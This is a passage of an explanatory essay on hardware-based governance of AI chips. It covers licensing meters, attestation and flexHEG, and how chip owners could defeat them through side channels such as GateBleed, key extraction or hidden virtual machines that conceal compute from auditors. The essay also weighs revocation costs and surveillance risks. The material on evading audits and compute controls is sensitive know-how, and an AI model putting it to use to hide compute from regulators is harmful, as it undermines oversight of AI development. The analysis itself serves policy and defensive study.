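Faults and altered values are a greater danger to licensing. CacheWarp made a login program treat a wrong password as correct by discarding a single write, and a licence check also gives a yes-or-no result. Gloria Z also mentions Plundervolt, which used a processor's voltage controls to cause errors in its calculations. The meter needs protection too, because an owner who can reset it needs no further licences. A data leak might still help an attacker indirectly, by making an ordinary software bug easier to exploit.

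Licensing does have one very valuable secret, the provider's private key. Anyone who stole it could issue licences for every chip that trusts it. But the provider can keep this key on an isolated machine that never runs a chip owner's code, whereas the keys for location and attestation have to be on chips the owner holds.

Continued operation matters because an owner can always disconnect a chip. A regulator can count a missing reply against the owner, but a chip may fail to reply because of a network fault, or because the data centre keeps its computers off the internet for security. A licence works without a connection, but the chip must stop when the meter stops, or the owner could get unlimited use by breaking the meter.

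Attested workloads can also fail when every part of the chip works correctly. An attestation covers one virtual machine, and the host may be running a second, unreported one. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the operator hides 1% of this capacity, the hidden part performs 10¹⁷ operations per second and reaches 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days. That total is the strict limit in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

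An auditor could look for hidden work by comparing the reports with the data centre's power use and network traffic. The auditor could also have a GPU run a quick calculation on a model that should already be in its memory, since having to load the model first would make the result late. None of these methods gives a precise total, but an operator would have to keep false figures consistent across all of them.

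### When the attacker owns the chip

A TEE is meant to protect a cloud customer from the machine's operator, but vendors can at least assume that the machine is in a guarded building. With a governance function, the building's owner may be the one who wants to break the chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that chip security has mostly protected users from other people, whereas in this case the users themselves may be the attackers.

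Many known flaws are more serious when the attacker is the chip's owner. StackWarp's moderate severity score, for example, understates the risk in this case, because an owner already has the high privileges that the attack needs. The owner can also delay updates and practise on spare chips.

CNAS distinguishes three settings, which O'Gara and colleagues define by how much attackers will spend and whether they mind getting caught. In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner spends little and is very keen to avoid discovery. Covert and open attackers both spend heavily, but only the covert attacker cares about being discovered.

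For the near term, CNAS suggests making chips tamper-evident, so that any attempt to open them leaves a permanent mark that occasional inspections could find. This is a sensible defence against covert physical attacks, including a device attached to the memory if the seal covers that too. But a program that steals a key through a side channel leaves the seal intact, and Foreshadow's discoverers said their attack left no trace in typical logs. Anyone attacking covertly would therefore have good reason to prefer software.

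A government could also pressure a manufacturer under its control to certify a false key or keep copies of real ones. As Gloria Z explains, anyone with that power can produce valid attestations without the chip. A treaty between rival states could hardly depend on manufacturers from only one of them. Such distrust already affects trade. According to TRT World, China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as back doors, which Nvidia denies.

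FlexHEG addresses this problem with published designs and shared control. The secure processor would accept new firmware only if enough parties signed it, for example three governments out of five. No single government could then change the rules. But any three could also block updates by refusing to sign, and chips that must install an update every three months would eventually stop working.

To prevent abuse of this power, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting chips return to a permanently approved version with minimal rules. That would reassure owners, but it conflicts with the need to fix flaws. If someone found a leak in the approved version, an attacker could switch a chip back to it, much as attackers could reinstall vulnerable firmware on AMD's early SEV chips.

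### Attacking 100,000 chips

The largest AI developers train models on more than 100,000 GPUs, so an attack that works on one chip may be of little use unless the attacker can repeat it cheaply. Suppose a technician needs one hour to get past the protection on each chip:

```
100,000 chips × 1 hour       = 100,000 hours
100,000 hours ÷ 2,000 hours  = 50 person-years
```

Fifty technicians could finish in a year. If each cost $100,000 a year, the work would cost $5 million, or $50 per chip. These figures are assumptions, but they suggest that an hour of labour is a weak barrier when a single chip might cost $30,000. An enclosure that destroyed the chip in one of every five attempts would be a much stronger barrier, because the attacker would lose 20,000 chips worth $600 million.

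A software attack may take years to develop, but a chip owner can then run it on every machine at once and give it to other owners. An update may stop it, however. CNAS and Petrie and colleagues both want chips to refuse to run without current firmware, which would fix such a flaw much faster than the voluntary updates for SGX did. This works as long as the flaw is not in the part that enforces the update.

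Unique keys increase the work needed for physical attacks. If every chip in a family had the same key, one hour of work would let an attacker impersonate all of them. With unique keys and a register of existing chips, the regulator expects one set of replies from each chip. An owner who wants to hide 100,000 chips must therefore extract 100,000 keys, which takes 50 person-years at an hour each. Unique keys do little against a software leak, because each machine can extract its own key.

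A regulator can also revoke a stolen key by refusing to accept anything signed with it. Two replies signed with the same key from distant places would be a clear sign of theft. But if the original chip doesn't reply and only the copy does, the regulator sees nothing unusual. Once a flaw becomes public, every key in the affected processor family is suspect, because nobody knows which owners exploited the flaw before it was fixed.

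The best response is to install a fix and then derive new keys, as Intel and AMD do. If the root secret has leaked, as it did on the EPYC Milan processor, new keys are no safer than the old ones, and the regulator may have to revoke the whole family. Suppose a family has a million chips, each earning $2 an hour. Shutting them down would cost their owners $48 million a day. If repairs took 52 days, the median manufacturer's delay for SGX fixes, the loss would be about $2.5 billion. If no update could restore trust and the owners had to replace the chips at $30,000 each, the replacements would cost $30 billion.

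Most of this burden would fall on owners who had done nothing wrong. A regulator would therefore be tempted to keep accepting the suspect chips, as the makers of the film player did with outdated PCs. A hostile government could exploit this dilemma by publishing an attack on chips that its rivals use, forcing their regulators to either shut the chips down or trust them.

Revoking trust in a chip family does less damage when the governance function only reports information. If a regulator stops trusting the family's location replies, the chips can keep working while inspectors check them in person. With licensing, the regulator would have to stop issuing licences, which would shut down honest owners' chips. Chips with a broken licence check would keep running, because they no longer need a valid licence.

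### GateBleed and leaks in AI hardware

AI chips can also have their own leaks. GateBleed is a leak in AMX, a matrix multiplication unit that Intel added to its server processors with the fourth generation of Xeon Scalable. Matrix multiplication is most of the work in running an AI model. To save power, the processor turns off idle parts of AMX, and it needs time to turn them back on.

Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found in *GATEBLEED* that this could delay a single AMX instruction by up to 20,000 clock cycles, compared with a gap of only around 200 between a cache hit and a miss. An attacker's program on the same core times an AMX instruction. If the instruction is fast, another program used the AMX unit recently.

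That is enough to reveal details of the other program's AI model. Some models send each input to one of several smaller networks, called experts, and the researchers could tell with 100% accuracy which expert had run. Some models also stop early when their confidence score is high, which happens more often with data from their training. By detecting these early stops, the researchers could tell with 81% accuracy whether a model had trained on a particular input. The timing difference was visible even when AMX ran inside an SGX enclave.

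The delay can also replace the cache as the last step of a Spectre attack. This version leaked 0.067 bits per second, so reading a 256-bit key would take a little over an hour. It evaded detection programs that look for the usual signs of such attacks.

*Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data*, a press release from NC State, warns that a hardware flaw can't simply be patched with an update and that redesigned processors take years to arrive. But the NC State researchers' paper reports partial remedies. Lenovo released firmware in June 2024 that mitigates the most serious variants. Turning AMX off whenever the processor switches programs would also work, but would increase power consumption by 2% to 12%.

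GateBleed is good evidence that a new kind of circuit brings new side channels, but weaker evidence about GPUs. It tested a unit inside an Intel processor, not one of the Nvidia GPUs that most governance proposals focus on. Similar leaks elsewhere are still plausible, because chips commonly turn off idle circuits to save power.

The leak creates a conflict between monitoring and privacy for a governance function. An auditor needs accurate counts to measure how much work a chip does, but those counts can reveal details of the work. Gloria Z cites the CounterSEVeillance attack, which used a processor's performance counters to extract secrets from confidential virtual machines. A meter that reports one total per month would reveal much less than one that anybody can read continuously, but it would also give an auditor less to check.

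### Can the security problems be fixed?

The people who propose these functions mostly agree that current hardware is not ready. CNAS writes that existing technologies need hardening before anyone relies on them against determined opponents. In January 2024, it estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate security with 18 months to four years of work, and it recommended public rewards for finding flaws. Nearly three years later, the main result was monitoring software that customers install themselves. No company had publicly committed to the full design, so this does not disprove the estimate.

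CNAS's argument is weaker where it presents existing products, such as the iPhone, as proof that the approach works. The iPhone's hardware prevents unauthorised applications, but the checkm8 exploit broke the boot code behind that protection, and Apple could not repair the phones it had already sold. The protection was still useful to Apple because most owners never tried to break it. A regulator could not count on the same restraint from a few determined owners with thousands of chips each.

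O'Gara and colleagues recommend several layers of defence. They say the governance function should run on small, trusted components, and that engineers should mathematically prove the most important parts correct. Research on small RISC-V cores supports this advice. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest regular audits against a security standard. These deserve less confidence, because Infineon's flawed signature code kept passing its certification evaluations. Location verification depends on keeping private keys from a chip's owner, and the paper lists how to do this as an open research question.

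Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible but unsure how secure it would be or how much it would add to the cost of computing. In theory, their design addresses several of the attacks in earlier sections. The secure processor does not share a core with the owner's programs, which removes the usual conditions for Spectre. The enclosure also contains the memory, so an attacker would have to open it to attach a device to the wires.

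The secure processor would have the difficult job of inspecting everything that enters or leaves a very fast AI chip, under rules that may change. A processor that can do this is likely to be larger and more complicated than one that only signs messages, and so harder to prove correct. Petrie and colleagues were also building a prototype from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 per unit, but they did not intend it to meet all the security requirements.

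Gloria Z, who wrote her post during a MIRI fellowship and speaks only for herself, is more optimistic. She calls the security issues "numerous and fixable" and argues that many flaws do not prove an approach wrong, because complex systems always have bugs. Commercial demand for private AI services gives companies a reason to keep fixing them. She thinks the hardest problem is that outsiders cannot check how manufacturers design and build chips and handle their keys.

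Most individual flaws have a fix. Intel corrected Foreshadow in later processors, and AMD changed how SEV-SNP derives keys so that an update could restore trust. But a governance function has to work throughout a chip's life, including before anyone publishes the next flaw. Rocket Lake resisted the attacks on SGX enclaves known at its release, but not the ones that followed. Customers can stop sending new secrets to a chip once they learn it is flawed, but a regulator cannot recover chips that left the country while the flaw was still secret.

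Commercial demand for security may also fall short of what governance needs. Gloria Z acknowledges that a company gains little from protecting its service against the most extreme attackers. Consistent with this, Intel and AMD have left physical attacks out of scope. A government that wanted protection against them would probably have to pay for it or require it by law.

Her view that auditability is the hardest problem is convincing for treaties between rival states, where neither side will trust the other's manufacturers. It is less convincing for export controls, because the US government may be willing to trust Nvidia's keys. The government's main concern is then whether the buyer can steal or misuse them.

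Deploying governance functions quickly also conflicts with making them secure. O'Gara and colleagues favour functions that can run on existing chips, because companies are producing large numbers of chips without any such function and new hardware may take years. But a function added by software has to use the chip's existing TEEs and keys, and it inherits all their known weaknesses. FlexHEG would avoid more of these weaknesses, but it needs chips that do not exist yet.

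### From AI chips to every computer

All these proposals focus on data-centre AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate by the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz that such chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000. A rule for AI chips can therefore leave most computing unaffected, and a regulator has few owners to supervise.

There would be some reasons to extend the functions beyond AI chips to consumer GPUs. Customers have bought large numbers of gaming GPUs and connected them to train AI models, in breach of Nvidia's terms. CNAS suggests that limited functions on consumer GPUs may be useful if governments restrict exports of these GPUs in future. Extending the functions to all PCs and phones would be a much larger step, and several of the defences that make sense for AI chips would no longer work.

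Physically inspecting a billion devices at an hour each would take 500,000 person-years. Sealed enclosures would be hard to justify on cheap products. A $100 enclosure adds little to the price of a $30,000 GPU but could double the price of a cheap phone.

Ordinary computers also run far more code from strangers. A web page can contain a Spectre attack, so an outsider might steal a governance key from a PC whose owner had done nothing wrong. The outsider could then use the key to disguise another machine. Keeping the key in a separate security processor, which many PCs and phones have, would reduce this risk, but the ROCA and EUCLEAK flaws were in this kind of chip.

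The greater variety of processors would not help enforcement. Under the assumed figures from the earlier example, there is a 94% chance that at least one of ten designs fails within a year, and people who wanted to avoid the rule could buy processors of that design. They could also use older devices that no longer receive updates. Requiring current firmware on every device might shut down millions of working computers when their support ended.

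False alarms would become a serious problem too. Suppose a function wrongly disables one device in 10,000 each year. In a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, staff would deal with ten cases a year. Among a billion devices there would be 100,000, and some of them might be in hospitals or power stations. A mistake in an update, or a stolen signing key, could disable far more at once.

People would also have reason to worry about surveillance. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency design with a built-in back door that gave officials access to private data. A function that only checks a licence needs to reveal much less, but owners would have to trust that later updates did not make it reveal more. A regulator could limit the harm by letting a device keep running after a failed check and only recording the failure. But the function would then not stop anyone from using the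 device, and the record would be only as reliable as the key that signed it.
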